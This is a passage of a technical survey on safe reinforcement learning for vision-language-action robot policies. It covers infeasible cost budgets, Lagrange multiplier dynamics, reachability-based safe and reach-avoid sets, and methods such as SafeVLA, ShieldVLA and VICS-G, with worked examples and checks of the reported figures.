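Suppose the robot always starts parked against a cabinet, so every episode begins with one step of contact. The cost is now 1 for standing still, 1 for fetching a cup in a clear kitchen, and 6 for fetching one in a blocked kitchen. The minimum cost is 1, so a budget of 0.5 is infeasible.

Zhang and colleagues print the update rule that they used for SafeVLA, with a step size of 0.035 and a starting value of 0.001:

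$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+0.035\,(J_C-b).$$

As printed, the rule does not stop the multiplier λ from going below zero, although the problem it solves requires λ ≥ 0. The multiplier rises by at least 0.035 × 0.5 = 0.0175 at every update, whatever the robot does, and reaches about 17.5 after 1,000 updates.

SafeVLA's policy update weights the reward by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 17.5 the reward's weight is about 5%. SafeVLA collects 32 × 128 = 4,096 steps for each policy update. If λ changes once per update, 1,000 updates take about 4 million of the 15 million steps in a navigation run. By the end of the run, λ would be about 64 and the reward's weight 1.5%.

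In principle this needn't reduce success any further. Above λ = 0.2 the best policy is always to fetch the cup in clear kitchens and leave it in blocked ones, which gives a success rate of 0.7 at a cost of 1. But the reward now has very little influence on a network that hasn't yet learned to grasp well, and random error in the cost signal can easily outweigh it. An infeasible budget can therefore also cause an avoidable loss of success. The owner sees a robot that fetches few cups and is still over budget, and may wrongly conclude that the penalty is too weak.

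A fast rise in the multiplier is weak evidence by itself that a budget cannot be met. SafeVLA starts from a policy called SPOC, which has a cost of about 13.5 on navigation, against a budget of 2.32. At that cost the multiplier rises by 0.39 per update, more than twenty times as fast as in the kitchen with the cabinet. Yet the budget was feasible, as Zhang and colleagues report that the cost usually fell below it within about a million steps and stayed there, while success kept improving and the multiplier took longer to settle. The better sign of infeasibility is a cost that stops falling while still above the budget, with a multiplier that keeps rising at a steady rate.

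Short runs can hide this sign. SafeDojo trains for 20 to 100 updates with a step size of 0.05. If the predicted cost stayed 0.1 above the budget throughout, the multiplier would rise by at most 0.5, which is too small to look like divergence.

A cap on the multiplier can hide it too. Tessler and colleagues keep λ below a maximum value, so under an infeasible budget the curve would flatten at the cap and look as if it had converged. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works out how high a cap must be for any reduction in cost to take priority over any gain in reward. It is enough that

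$$\lambda>\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}\,H_\Delta\,P_{\min}},$$

where R_max is the largest reward, T a point in the trajectory, H_Δ the smallest non-zero difference between two costs, and P_min the smallest probability of reaching a given state. With R_max and H_Δ both 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100 and P_min = 0.01, the threshold is about 27,000. This is a cautious worst-case figure, but it shows that a multiplier of 20 or 50 can't be taken as "practically infinite" without knowing the scale of the problem.

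### Genuine conflict looks healthy

In the original kitchens, where standing still incurs no cost, the same budget of 0.5 produces quite different curves. When λ is below 0.2, the robot attempts too many blocked retrievals, so its cost exceeds the budget and λ rises. When λ is above 0.2, the robot attempts too few and λ falls. With a well-behaved learner, λ settles at 0.2, the cost at 0.5 and the success rate at 0.8, and the reward keeps 83% of its weight. Every curve has converged and the constraint is satisfied, but the robot leaves one cup in five on the shelf.

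| Situation | Multiplier | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 2, no conflict | falls to 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Budget 0.5, genuine conflict | settles at 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Budget 0.5, a harmless route exists but training never finds it | settles at 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Budget 0.5, every episode costs at least 1 | keeps rising | 1.0 or more | 0.7 or less |

The multiplier's value of 0.2 is the extra success that one more unit of budget would allow, since each blocked retrieval incurs a cost of 5. A multiplier that settles above zero therefore shows that the budget is limiting success. But it measures this trade-off only among the policies the robot has learned. If a harmless way round the glasses existed but training had never tried it, the curves would be identical, as the third row shows, and the whole loss would be avoidable.

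The SafeVLA run with the strictest budget could belong in the second or third row, because its cost ended almost exactly at the limit.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier reflects only the average across starting states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives each starting state s its own multiplier, λ(s), and trains a second neural network to output it. The method requires the expected cost to stay within a limit, d, from every state where that is possible. The size of λ(s) indicates which of three situations the state is in.

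- *Zero*: the robot can follow its preferred policy from this state and stay under the limit.
- *Finite and positive*: the limit can be met, and it is restricting what the robot does.
- *Infinite*: no policy meets the limit from this state.

The multiplier at state s changes in proportion to the expected cost from s minus the limit d. If every policy exceeds the limit from s, this difference is always positive, so the multiplier rises toward infinity.

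Their simplest illustration is emergency braking. A car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop. At 20 m/s that is 40 metres, so no policy can avoid hitting an obstacle 30 metres ahead. In the cup example with a limit of 0.5 in every kitchen, λ(s) would be 0 in the clear kitchens and 0.2 in the blocked ones. These separate values are more useful than a single multiplier of 0.2 because they show where the robot is giving up success. If only some kitchens had the cabinet, the multipliers would diverge in those kitchens alone.

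Ma and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which an agent moves around an arena full of obstacles. The limit allowed dangerous actions on 10% of steps. In 100 test episodes, their agent exceeded it 3 times on one task and 8 times on the other, while three methods that constrain only the average exceeded it in 47 to 77 episodes. But their agent also collected the least reward on both tasks. In one recorded episode, the multiplier was high while moving blocks surrounded the agent, which turned and waited. The multiplier dropped quickly once the blocks had moved away.

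The method's proof shows that infeasibility makes the multiplier diverge, but a large multiplier does not prove infeasibility, because a policy that handles a feasible state badly also keeps its cost above the limit there. This is why the learning speeds matter. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives conditions under which such methods converge to a locally optimal policy. The cost estimates must update fastest and the multiplier slowest, so that the multiplier reflects the overall trend of feasibility rather than the policy's temporary mistakes.

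Real networks don't output infinity, so Ma and colleagues treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a threshold they chose to suit the scale of their rewards and costs. If a delivered cup earned 20 instead of 1, the multiplier in a blocked kitchen would settle at 4, and the rule would label the kitchen infeasible even though the robot could meet the limit by standing still.

### Limits that can't hold together

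A robot often has several limits at once, and it may be able to meet any one of them but not all of them together. Suppose the robot is holding a hot pan. One limit allows it to keep holding the pan in at most 50% of episodes, because the gripper overheats. Another allows it to put the pan down on a bare wooden surface in at most 40%. If there is no other surface, it must do one or the other in every episode, but the limits cover only 90% of episodes, so it can't meet both.

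During training, the robot can meet either limit by switching to the other violation, so each cost will probably dip below its limit from time to time. But the two excesses always add up to at least 0.1, so with SafeVLA's step size, the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.0035 per update. An engineer should therefore watch the sum rather than each multiplier separately. Zhang and colleagues' equations add SafeVLA's five types of violation into one cost with one multiplier, so a clash between two types would appear only as a high total.

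Chiefari and colleagues explain why general constraints are harder to handle than budgets alone. A learner with only budgets can satisfy them all by doing nothing, but general constraints have no such action, and a learner may gain by repeatedly violating one constraint while satisfying another by a huge margin. They prove that, in their setting, this can't go on indefinitely when Slater's parameter is positive.

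Adding a minimum success rate as a second constraint exposes a genuine conflict. The robot can easily keep its cost to at most 0.5 or succeed at least 90% of the time, but it can't do both, because 90% success has a cost of at least 1. The multipliers therefore diverge, whereas with the cost constraint alone the robot would have reached only 80% success with no sign of the conflict.

*Operator Splitting* contains such an example, in which an agent crosses a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles and 5% of its moves go astray. One limit applies to its discounted frequency of hitting obstacles and the other to a discounted path cost, which is 1 for an agent that never arrives and 0.396 for one that ignores the obstacles. With the path limit at 0.9, tightening the obstacle limit from 0.0002 to 0.00002 makes the problem infeasible. Tightening the path limit to 0.6 as well produces a policy that seems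 to choose at random between heading for the destination by a route that isn't safe enough and wandering in a part of the grid without obstacles.

The algorithm in that paper also measures how far the limits are from being feasible. It alternates between a solution that obeys the dynamics and one that obeys the limits, and keeps a running total of the difference between them. If some policy satisfies all the constraints, the total settles. Otherwise it drifts, and the change per iteration converges to the *minimal displacement vector*, the smallest shift of the constraints that would make them feasible. This vector is non-zero exactly when the problem is infeasible. With linear limits, the algorithm also returns the best policy for the shifted problem.

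The drift can stay at one value for many iterations before it reaches its limiting value, which would mislead anyone who stopped early. The paper therefore treats a problem as infeasible when the policy's occupancy measure has stopped changing and still violates a budget.

Which concession is smallest depends on the units, which matters to anyone who plans to relax the limits deliberately. Suppose the demand is 90% success at a cost of 0.5. If success is measured as a fraction between 0 and 1, the nearest achievable combination is 80.4% at a cost of 0.52, so almost all the concession is in success. If success is measured in percentage points, the nearest combination is almost exactly 90% at a cost of 1.0, so the concession is in the budget. The paper measures distance between occupancy measures, which involves a similar but implicit choice. The method also needs a finite world with known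 dynamics, so it can check a simplified model of a robot's task but not a policy that works from camera images.

### Recovery steps

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids a slowly changing multiplier. At each update it predicts how small changes in the policy would affect reward and cost, then takes the best step that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The size of each step is limited, and sometimes no permitted step brings the cost within the budget. Ma and colleagues call this the recovery issue, because the designer has to supply a separate rule for it. The usual rule is to ignore the reward and reduce the cost as far as the step limit allows.

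A recovery step therefore means that the budget cannot be met in one step from the current policy. If the robot starts at a cost of 10, the budget is 0.5 and each step can remove 1 unit of cost, CPO takes nine recovery steps in a row even though the budget is feasible. In the kitchen with the cabinet, the recovery steps never end. CPO would then ignore the reward completely, whereas the Lagrangian method still gives it a few per cent of the weight. Engineers can log the share of updates that are recovery steps, and a share that stays near 100% long after the cost has stopped falling is a warning that the budget may be infeasible.

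Constrained policy optimization (CPO) can miss a feasible limit. In Ma and colleagues' two arena tasks, dangerous actions were limited to 10% of steps. CPO ended at 13.2% and 16.7%, while their own method ended at 6.4% and 6.1%, which shows that the limit could be met. They attribute the poor performance of such methods in general to approximation errors and the recovery rule.

### What can imitate an infeasible budget

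Several faults in training also keep the cost above the budget. How well Lagrangian methods balance performance against constraints is partly an empirical question, and Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) study it empirically in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with robotics among the intended applications. Each fault below has a check that distinguishes it from real infeasibility.

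**Step size.** If the multiplier grows too slowly, it stays too small to change the policy. With a step size of 0.0001 in the original kitchens, the multiplier reaches only about 0.1 after 1,000 updates. This is below 0.2, so the robot still attempts every blocked retrieval, and its cost is three times the budget. With a step size of 0.035, the multiplier would pass 0.2 after six updates. Repeating the run with a step size ten times larger can test for this problem. If the cost then falls below the budget, the budget was feasible.

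**Oscillation.** Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the usual update is what control engineers call integral control. The multiplier is the accumulated sum of past excesses, so it stays high long after the excess has gone. If a robot spends its first 50 updates at a cost of 10 with a budget of 0.5, the multiplier reaches 16.6. Even if the cost then drops to 0, the multiplier falls by only 0.0175 per update and needs about 940 updates to get back to 0.2. For most of that time the reward has little weight and success may be poor, which looks like the infeasible case except that the cost is *under* the budget.

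Stooke and colleagues add terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change, which damps the oscillations. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that oscillations remain a problem even then, and trace them to sensitive settings and a delayed response. Their own controller reduces violations by up to 74%, so infeasible limits cannot have caused the violations it removed.

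The robot's behaviour can also swing from one extreme to the other around a multiplier of 0.2, so that a policy saved at the wrong moment has a cost of 1.5. Averaging the cost over several full swings helps show whether the budget is feasible. If it is, the average is near or below the limit, whereas under an infeasible budget the cost never falls below the limit.

Some remedies for oscillation also remove the sign that a budget cannot be met. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated sum of excesses grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average of recent excesses. With a constant excess of 0.5, that average levels off at 0.5 and the multiplier levels off with it. An engineer who uses such a rule has to watch the cost, because the multiplier won't diverge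 even when the budget is impossible.

The choice of rule also affected SafeVLA's results. Zhang and colleagues tried two other versions of the Lagrangian method on navigation, which had test costs of 1.64 and 3.33, compared with 1.854 for the standard version. If the budget was again 2.32, an engineer who had tried only the version with a cost of 3.33 might have thought the budget too strict.

**Poor cost estimates.** If a learned predictor adds 0.6 to the true cost of every episode, a budget of 0.5 appears unreachable even for a robot that stands still. Random error is less harmful because it averages out, but it can make a single batch misleading. In the cup example at a budget of 0.5, one episode in ten has a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the average of 32 episodes has a standard error of about 0.27. Freezing the policy and counting violations directly over 1,000 episodes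 checks the estimate and reduces the standard error to about 0.05. Tessler and colleagues build part of this check into training by updating the multiplier from measured costs and using the learned estimate only to guide the policy.

**Discounting mismatch.** In their method, the policy learns from a discounted penalty, while the multiplier responds to the true constraint. This works if every policy that is locally best on the discounted penalty also satisfies the constraint, which their proof assumes. Otherwise, the robot can reduce its penalty by causing the same damage later, while the multiplier keeps rising. Recording the discounted and undiscounted costs for the same episodes can reveal this problem. If the discounted cost falls while the undiscounted cost stays level, discounting is the likely cause, and retraining with γ closer to 1 should help.

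**Weak exploration.** The robot may be stuck with a policy where every small change raises the cost, even though a very different policy would meet the budget. Tessler and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid seem to include such a case. The limit on average motor torque was 25%, and the version with an adaptive multiplier met it, using 24.3% and earning almost as much reward as the run without a penalty. The humanoid used 28.6% with no penalty, and 28.1%, 28.5% and 30.5% with fixed penalty weights of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Anyone who saw only those four runs would probably have called the limit infeasible, because increasing the penalty ten-million-fold had not reduced the torque.

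One can test whether a budget is feasible by starting training from different policies, including one that barely moves, or by training on cost alone. A single run that gets under the budget proves it feasible. If all the runs stop at about the same cost above the budget, infeasibility becomes the more likely explanation, but four humanoid runs did this even though the budget could be met.

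## The view that feasibility depends on the state and the policy

The previous two views disagree about how often a robot can meet its budget, but both measure cost as an average over many episodes. Some researchers object to averaging because it hides where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what it can do next, which determine whether it can still avoid harm. They instead ask whether the robot can stay safe, or finish the task safely, from each state it may reach.

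*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment. The paper also notes that the right limit on average cost varies from task to task and takes engineering intuition to choose. Ma and colleagues' earlier method of giving every starting state its own Lagrange multiplier shows which starting states are dangerous, but it still limits an expected sum of costs. The methods below limit the cost at the worst moment instead.

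### The worst moment

Control engineers call this approach Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the robot is breaking a rule in state s and zero or positive otherwise. The margin could be the distance to the nearest glass minus the clearance that the owner wants. The value of a state is the lowest margin that the robot will meet from there on if it acts as safely as possible:

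$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

If V(s) ≥ 0, some policy can avoid every future violation, so s belongs to the safe set. If V(s) < 0, every policy breaks the rule sooner or later. (Yu and colleagues use the opposite sign, and call this set the largest feasible set.)

Computing V doesn't require a search through whole futures. The lowest margin from now on is either the present one or the lowest one from the next state onwards, so

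$$V(s)=\min\bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\bigr\},$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation in this form. It is a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the terms where this equation takes the minimum.

Suppose a wheeled robot facing a shelf of glasses can be in one of three states. When parked, it has a margin of 20 cm and can wait or set off. When rolling, it has a margin of 5 cm but is going too fast to avoid contact. When in contact, it has a margin of −1 cm and remains in that state. The calculation starts with each state's own margin and applies the equation to all three states at once.

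| State | Margin | Value after one sweep | Value after two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 20 | min(20, max(20, 5)) = 20 | 20 |
| Rolling | 5 | min(5, −1) = −1 | −1 |
| Contact | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The rolling robot isn't breaking any rule, but its value is −1 because it cannot prevent the collision. The parked robot keeps its value of 20 because it can wait. If it stood on a slope and couldn't wait, its value would drop to 5 in the first sweep and to −1 in the second.

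A neural network has to estimate V from experience, and there the plain equation causes trouble, because it can have many solutions. For the parked robot it reads V = min(20, max(V, −1)), and any number from −1 to 20 satisfies it. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues removed the ambiguity with a discount:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\bigr\}.$$

With the discount, 20 is the only solution for the parked robot. But the discount also distorts the other values, because it mixes in some of the present margin at every step. With γ = 0.99, setting off has a value of −0.73, which correctly marks it as unsafe. With γ = 0.9, the value is +1.64, so a robot relying on it would set off and hit the glasses. In this example, γ has to be above about 0.963 for setting off to be marked as unsafe.

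### Earlier methods

A robot that always takes the action with the highest safety value is as safe as it can be, but it ignores its task. Yu and colleagues point out that the robot has to take the safest action only on the edge of the safe set, and can pursue its reward anywhere further inside. Their policy therefore maximises reward without ever breaking the rule when it starts inside the safe set. If it starts outside, a violation is unavoidable, so the policy ignores reward and keeps the worst violation as small as possible.

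Dividing the starting states this way has a weakness in the kitchen where the robot starts in contact with the cabinet. Every start is outside the safe set, so the objective would give no weight to fetching the cup, even though the robot could back away and then fetch it. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by steering the robot back into the safe set, where possible, with the least total violation.

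*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the division at every state, so a robot that has backed away from the cabinet goes on to fetch the cup. Its method, FISOR, learns only from recorded data. It first estimates the safe set, then trains a policy to maximise reward inside the set and minimise violations outside it. Because the estimate is fixed before the policy is trained, errors in the reward and safety estimates don't compound each other during training. On a standard offline benchmark, FISOR was the only method to meet the safety requirement in every task, and it earned the highest reward in most. However, its safe set includes only states that the recorded actions can keep safe. If the data contains no hard braking, a state that only hard braking could keep safe is classified as unsafe.

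This approach can also handle budgets above zero. Yu and colleagues treat the remaining budget as part of the state, so that exceeding the budget becomes the violation to avoid.

### ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use reachability to train VLA policies. The method has three parts.

1. *A margin from images.* A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, rates each camera frame on several short questions, such as how near the closest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a severity score. A simple regression then turns the score into a margin, using only a label for each recorded episode that tells whether anything unsafe happened in it.
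2. *A safety critic.* A second network estimates Q(o, a), the discounted worst margin that follows if the robot takes action a when it sees image o. It goes on learning from stored runs while the policy trains.
3. *A switch.* If the critic's value for the policy's own action is above a threshold δ, the update uses task reward alone. Otherwise the update ignores reward and shifts the action in the direction that the critic rates as safer.

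The finished policy runs by itself, without the critic or the vision-language model.

A cost budget remains but has a smaller role. The strength of the recovery updates follows the same rule as a Lagrange multiplier. In SafeVLA, an infeasible budget would shrink the weight of the reward in every state. In ShieldVLA, the reward keeps its full weight wherever the critic's value is above δ, and the recovery strength has a cap. Reward and recovery updates still change the same network, so very strong recovery updates could outweigh the reward in practice.

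The five test environments are all simulated. One is a car seen from above that can't stop, so doing nothing is not an available policy. It travels at 0.6 units per second and turns at up to 1.1 radians per second, so its minimum turning radius is about 0.55 units. The obstacles have a radius of 0.25, and the car must stay 0.3 away from them. A car driving straight at an obstacle must therefore start its tightest turn at least 0.40 units before the forbidden zone. If it is still heading straight at the obstacle 0.30 units from the zone, it is already outside the safe set, because it can no longer turn in time to avoid a violation.

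The other environments are a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) in a walled arena, navigation and fetching from Safety-CHORES, and a Franka arm that reaches past a cylinder. Success means reaching the goal with no violation at all, so the figures for SafeVLA are lower than those that Zhang and colleagues reported. (For the car, an appendix defines success as reaching the goal, without the second condition.)

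| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.22 at cost 2.66 | 0.32 at cost 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot | 0.34 at cost 14.6 | 0.54 at cost 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.59 at cost 1.82 | 0.68 at cost 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 0.34 at cost 8.98 | 0.49 at cost 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka arm | 0.34 at cost 13.4 | 0.45 at cost 3.50 | 74% |

Tayal and Nambi state that ShieldVLA reduces cost by 57% on average and raises success by 0.13. The success figure agrees with their table, but the cost figure doesn't. The mean of the five reductions is 47%, and the summed costs fall from 41.46 to 18.64, a 55% reduction. The improvement is still large, and both measures improve in every environment.

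Tayal and Nambi tested whether the switch contributes anything beyond the critic by keeping the trained critic and replacing the switch with a penalty that subtracts the critic's estimate of danger in every state. On the TurtleBot task, the penalty version had a success rate of 0.33 at a cost of 7.80, compared with 0.54 at 6.90 for the switch. Both versions used the same robot, arena and critic, so the penalty version's shortfall of 21 percentage points was avoidable. With 200 episodes per version, the gap is more than four standard errors, but the test covers only one environment. The penalty version nearly matches SafeVLA's success rate of 0.34 at about half the cost, which suggests that in this environment the critic accounts for most of the drop in cost and the switch accounts for the gain in success.

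The threshold matters too. On the car task, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 increased success from 0.42 to 0.46 and cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82. At 0.15, success was 0.41 and the cost only 0.08. (The paper identifies the last setting in this series, 0.2, with the main result for the car, but its success rate is 0.37 there and 0.32 in the main table.)

ShieldVLA still has many avoidable failures. In the Franka environment, Tayal and Nambi placed every target so that a collision-free path to it exists, but the arm still fails, or breaks the safety rule on the way, in 55% of episodes.

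### Errors in the learned critic

Some of that loss probably comes from the critic. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded margin with a plain collision signal, success on the TurtleBot task fell from 0.54 to 0.31. They explain that the plain signal gives no information away from the obstacle, so the switch triggers recovery too early and keeps the robot out of safe areas. On fetching, however, the plain signal raised success from 0.49 to 0.60, so the graded margin isn't always better. They describe all their safety claims as empirical, because the mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over to a neural network trained on limited data.

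Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, point out that a critic has less to learn from as the policy gets safer, because it learns about danger from violations and a safer policy produces fewer of them. They prove that the upper bound on the critic's error grows as violations become rarer. In most of their 14 simulated environments, fewer than 1% of the stored steps were violations by the end of training, and the cost still jumped occasionally.

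Their remedy is a second policy that stays close to the first but deliberately breaks the rule, which is acceptable in a simulator. In most environments it raised the share of violations about tenfold, and the cost stayed near zero. ShieldVLA's critic also learns from older stored runs, which should reduce the problem, but Tayal and Nambi list very rare unsafe events as a limitation of their method.

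### Reach-avoid sets

The main objection to using the safe set is that a robot can stay safe forever without doing its task. In the cup example from the first section, the robot can stand still in any kitchen, so every kitchen is in the safe set, including those where glasses block the way. Even a perfect safety critic would not show that the robot can't safely reach the cup in a blocked kitchen. If the reward also increased as the robot got closer to the cup, a policy trained with ShieldVLA's switch would probably drive up to the glasses and wait there until time ran out.

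A *reach-avoid set* contains the states from which some policy can reach the goal without breaking a rule on the way. It needs a second margin, g(s), which is zero or positive at the goal and negative elsewhere. The value of a state is then

$$W(s)=\max_\pi\,\max_{t\ge 0}\,\min\Bigl\{g(s_t),\ \min_{k\le t}\ell(s_k)\Bigr\},$$

and the state is in the reach-avoid set if W(s) ≥ 0. The inner minimum is the lowest safety margin up to time t, so a route counts only if it arrives and was safe all the way. The Bellman equation becomes

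$$W(s)=\min\bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max\{g(s),\ \max_a W(s')\}\bigr\}.$$

In the three-state example, suppose the cup stands just behind the glasses, so that contact now leads to the cup. Let g be 1 at the cup and −1 everywhere else. Contact has a reach-avoid value of −1 because its safety margin is −1, and the rolling and parked states inherit that value. The parked robot has a safety value of 20 and a reach-avoid value of −1, so it can stay safe indefinitely but can't get the cup safely. If someone clears a second route with a margin of 5 cm throughout, the parked robot's reach-avoid value rises to 1.

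With a limit of zero violations, and episodes that end at the goal, the two sets divide the starting states according to the definitions in the first section:

- Outside the safe set, the limit is infeasible.
- Inside the safe set but outside the reach-avoid set, there is a genuine conflict, provided that the robot could reach the goal if violations were allowed.
- Inside the reach-avoid set, any failure to finish safely is avoidable.

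In the cup example, 70% of kitchens are in the reach-avoid set, which is why the best achievable safe-success rate is 0.7.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, adapted reinforcement learning to this value. They added a discount to the equation and proved that the resulting algorithm can approximate the set arbitrarily closely from the inside. Every state in the exact solution of the discounted equation therefore belongs to the set. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network's approximation, so they treat the network's output as untrusted, and a second controller checks it against a model of the robot before the robot acts.

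*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) defines the largest such set under worst-case disturbances. No policy can guarantee reaching the target safely from outside this set. The set shrinks if the designer allows for stronger disturbances, such as a more slippery floor, so whether a conflict is genuine depends partly on that choice.

### Feasible-future decoding

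Someone who already owns a robot may have only one policy and no way to retrain it. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how likely that particular policy is to finish safely after each action it might take next. The policy is *frozen*, meaning its weights don't change, and the method corrects only its choice of action.

An action that breaks no rule now can still make it impossible for the current policy to complete the task safely. Nguyen and colleagues call this a *safe dead end*. For example, a robot might turn into a narrow gap without touching anything and then never find its way out.

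Their theorem tells how to correct the policy's choice. Let H be everything the robot has seen and done so far, a the next short block of actions, and ξ everything that follows. They start from the probabilities of all possible futures under the frozen policy and keep only those that complete the task within the budget. They then weight the remaining futures by reward and cost, and add up all the futures that begin with the same a. The result is

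$$q(a\mid H)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid H)\;e^{\beta R_{\text{now}}-\kappa C_{\text{now}}}\;Z(H,a),$$

$$Z(H,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\text{task completed within budget}\}\;e^{\beta R_{\text{later}}-\kappa C_{\text{later}}}\Bigr].$$

Here π(a | H) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and β and κ are fixed weights on reward and cost. The new factor is Z, the *feasible-future mass*. If both weights are zero, Z is the probability of completing the task safely after a, and the theorem reduces to Bayes' rule, giving the probability that the policy chose a given that the task was completed safely.

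Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four actions:

| Action | Policy's probability | Breaks a rule now | Chance of safe completion | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8/27 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Viable, hard to finish | 2/27 | no | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Viable, easy to finish | 1/27 | no | 1 | 2/3 |

The policy gives the shortcut the highest probability. A check on the next move removes the shortcut, but the dead end then has 8/11 of the remaining probability. The correct action is the one the policy originally made least likely. No rule that checks only the next move can fix this in general, because a viable action and a dead end may look the same at that step.

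Calculating Z exactly would mean simulating many futures at every step, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses an approximation that needs less computation. It usually keeps the policy's action. It intervenes when the robot is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision, end the episode at the wrong moment, or do something explicitly forbidden. It then compares the policy's action with the 12 most likely ones and scores each by its likelihood, its immediate risk and a correction for the future. The correction is a fixed formula that favours turning and penalises moves the robot has recently repeated. It can change the relative weight of two actions by a factor of at most about 3.7, whereas a true dead end should have a weight of zero. The method also relies on signals that a real robot may not have, such as safety costs supplied by the simulator.

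In one navigation episode, the robot has to find an apple. With ordinary sampling from the policy, it keeps retrying forward moves that fail and never reaches the apple, at a cost of 23. RCD, a local safety rule that considers only immediate risk, ends the episode early at a cost of 3, also without reaching the apple. VICS-G takes the same first 68 actions as ordinary sampling, then replaces some of the failed moves with turns and backward moves, and the robot reaches the apple at a cost of 11.

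The successful run shows that the task was feasible with a cost limit of 11, so the other two failures were avoidable under that limit. It is unknown whether any policy could have reached the apple at a cost of 3 or less. Nguyen and colleagues selected this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method helps.

The full tests cover three Safety-CHORES tasks, each with a policy trained for the task alone and one trained with SafeVLA's method.

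| Setting | Ordinary sampling | Local rule (RCD) | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, task-only | 0.894 at cost 1.656 | 0.775 at cost 0.931 | 0.894 at cost 1.625 |
| Picking up, SafeVLA | 0.925 at cost 0.400 | 0.850 at cost 0.256 | 0.931 at cost 0.344 |
| Navigation, task-only | 0.780 at cost 7.965 | 0.675 at cost 0.930 | 0.755 at cost 3.385 |
| Navigation, SafeVLA | 0.850 at cost 1.120 | 0.815 at cost 0.255 | 0.850 at cost 0.855 |
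| Fetching, task-only | 0.488 at cost 15.052 | 0.308 at cost 2.965 | 0.512 at cost 10.779 |
| Fetching, SafeVLA | 0.570 at cost 3.465 | 0.366 at cost 1.744 | 0.558 at cost 3.006 |

VICS-G reduced the average cost in all six settings, by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success never fell by more than 2.5 points. The largest reduction came with the largest loss of success. If these averages hold up, some of the cost was avoidable even with the existing network.

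The local rule reached much lower costs, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points and its episodes were shorter. Its formula suggests that this happened because, after a collision, the rule penalizes every action except those that end the episode or a subtask, which makes giving up more attractive. VICS-G uses the same risk score but also checks that the target is in view before it accepts an ending, which may explain part of its advantage.

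The evidence that the correction for the future helps is weak. Nguyen and colleagues compared VICS-G with an otherwise identical version without the correction. The correction lowered the average cost in four of the six settings, but every confidence interval for the change in cost included zero. On navigation with the task-only policy, it reduced success by 3 points (interval 0.5 to 6). The gains in the table therefore seem to come mostly from breaking off repeated failures.

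A version that simulates futures came closer to testing the theorem itself. Once, early in the episode, it runs four simulated continuations of each of up to three actions and picks the action whose continuations most often complete the task without harm. On the fetching task with the SafeVLA policy, safe success rose from 48 of 172 episodes (27.9%) to 52 (30.2%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

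In the same experiment, ordinary sampling completed 57.0% of the tasks but only 28.5% without incurring any cost, so half of the successes involved some violation. Nobody has worked out how many of those tasks can be solved without a violation. Doing so would require computing the reach-avoid set for each one.

### One policy's failure and every policy's failure

Nguyen and colleagues stress that a feasible-future mass of zero describes the frozen policy. It doesn't mean that every controller would fail from the same state. The robot in the narrow gap may need 20 backward moves in a row. If its policy gives each move a probability of 1%, the robot will get out about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, but a simple planner that reverses out would succeed every time.

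The same distinction applies to safety without a goal, which gives four different sets:

| | This policy | Some policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids every future violation | the policy's own feasible set | the safe set |
| Reaches the goal without a violation | the policy's own reach-avoid set | the largest reach-avoid set |

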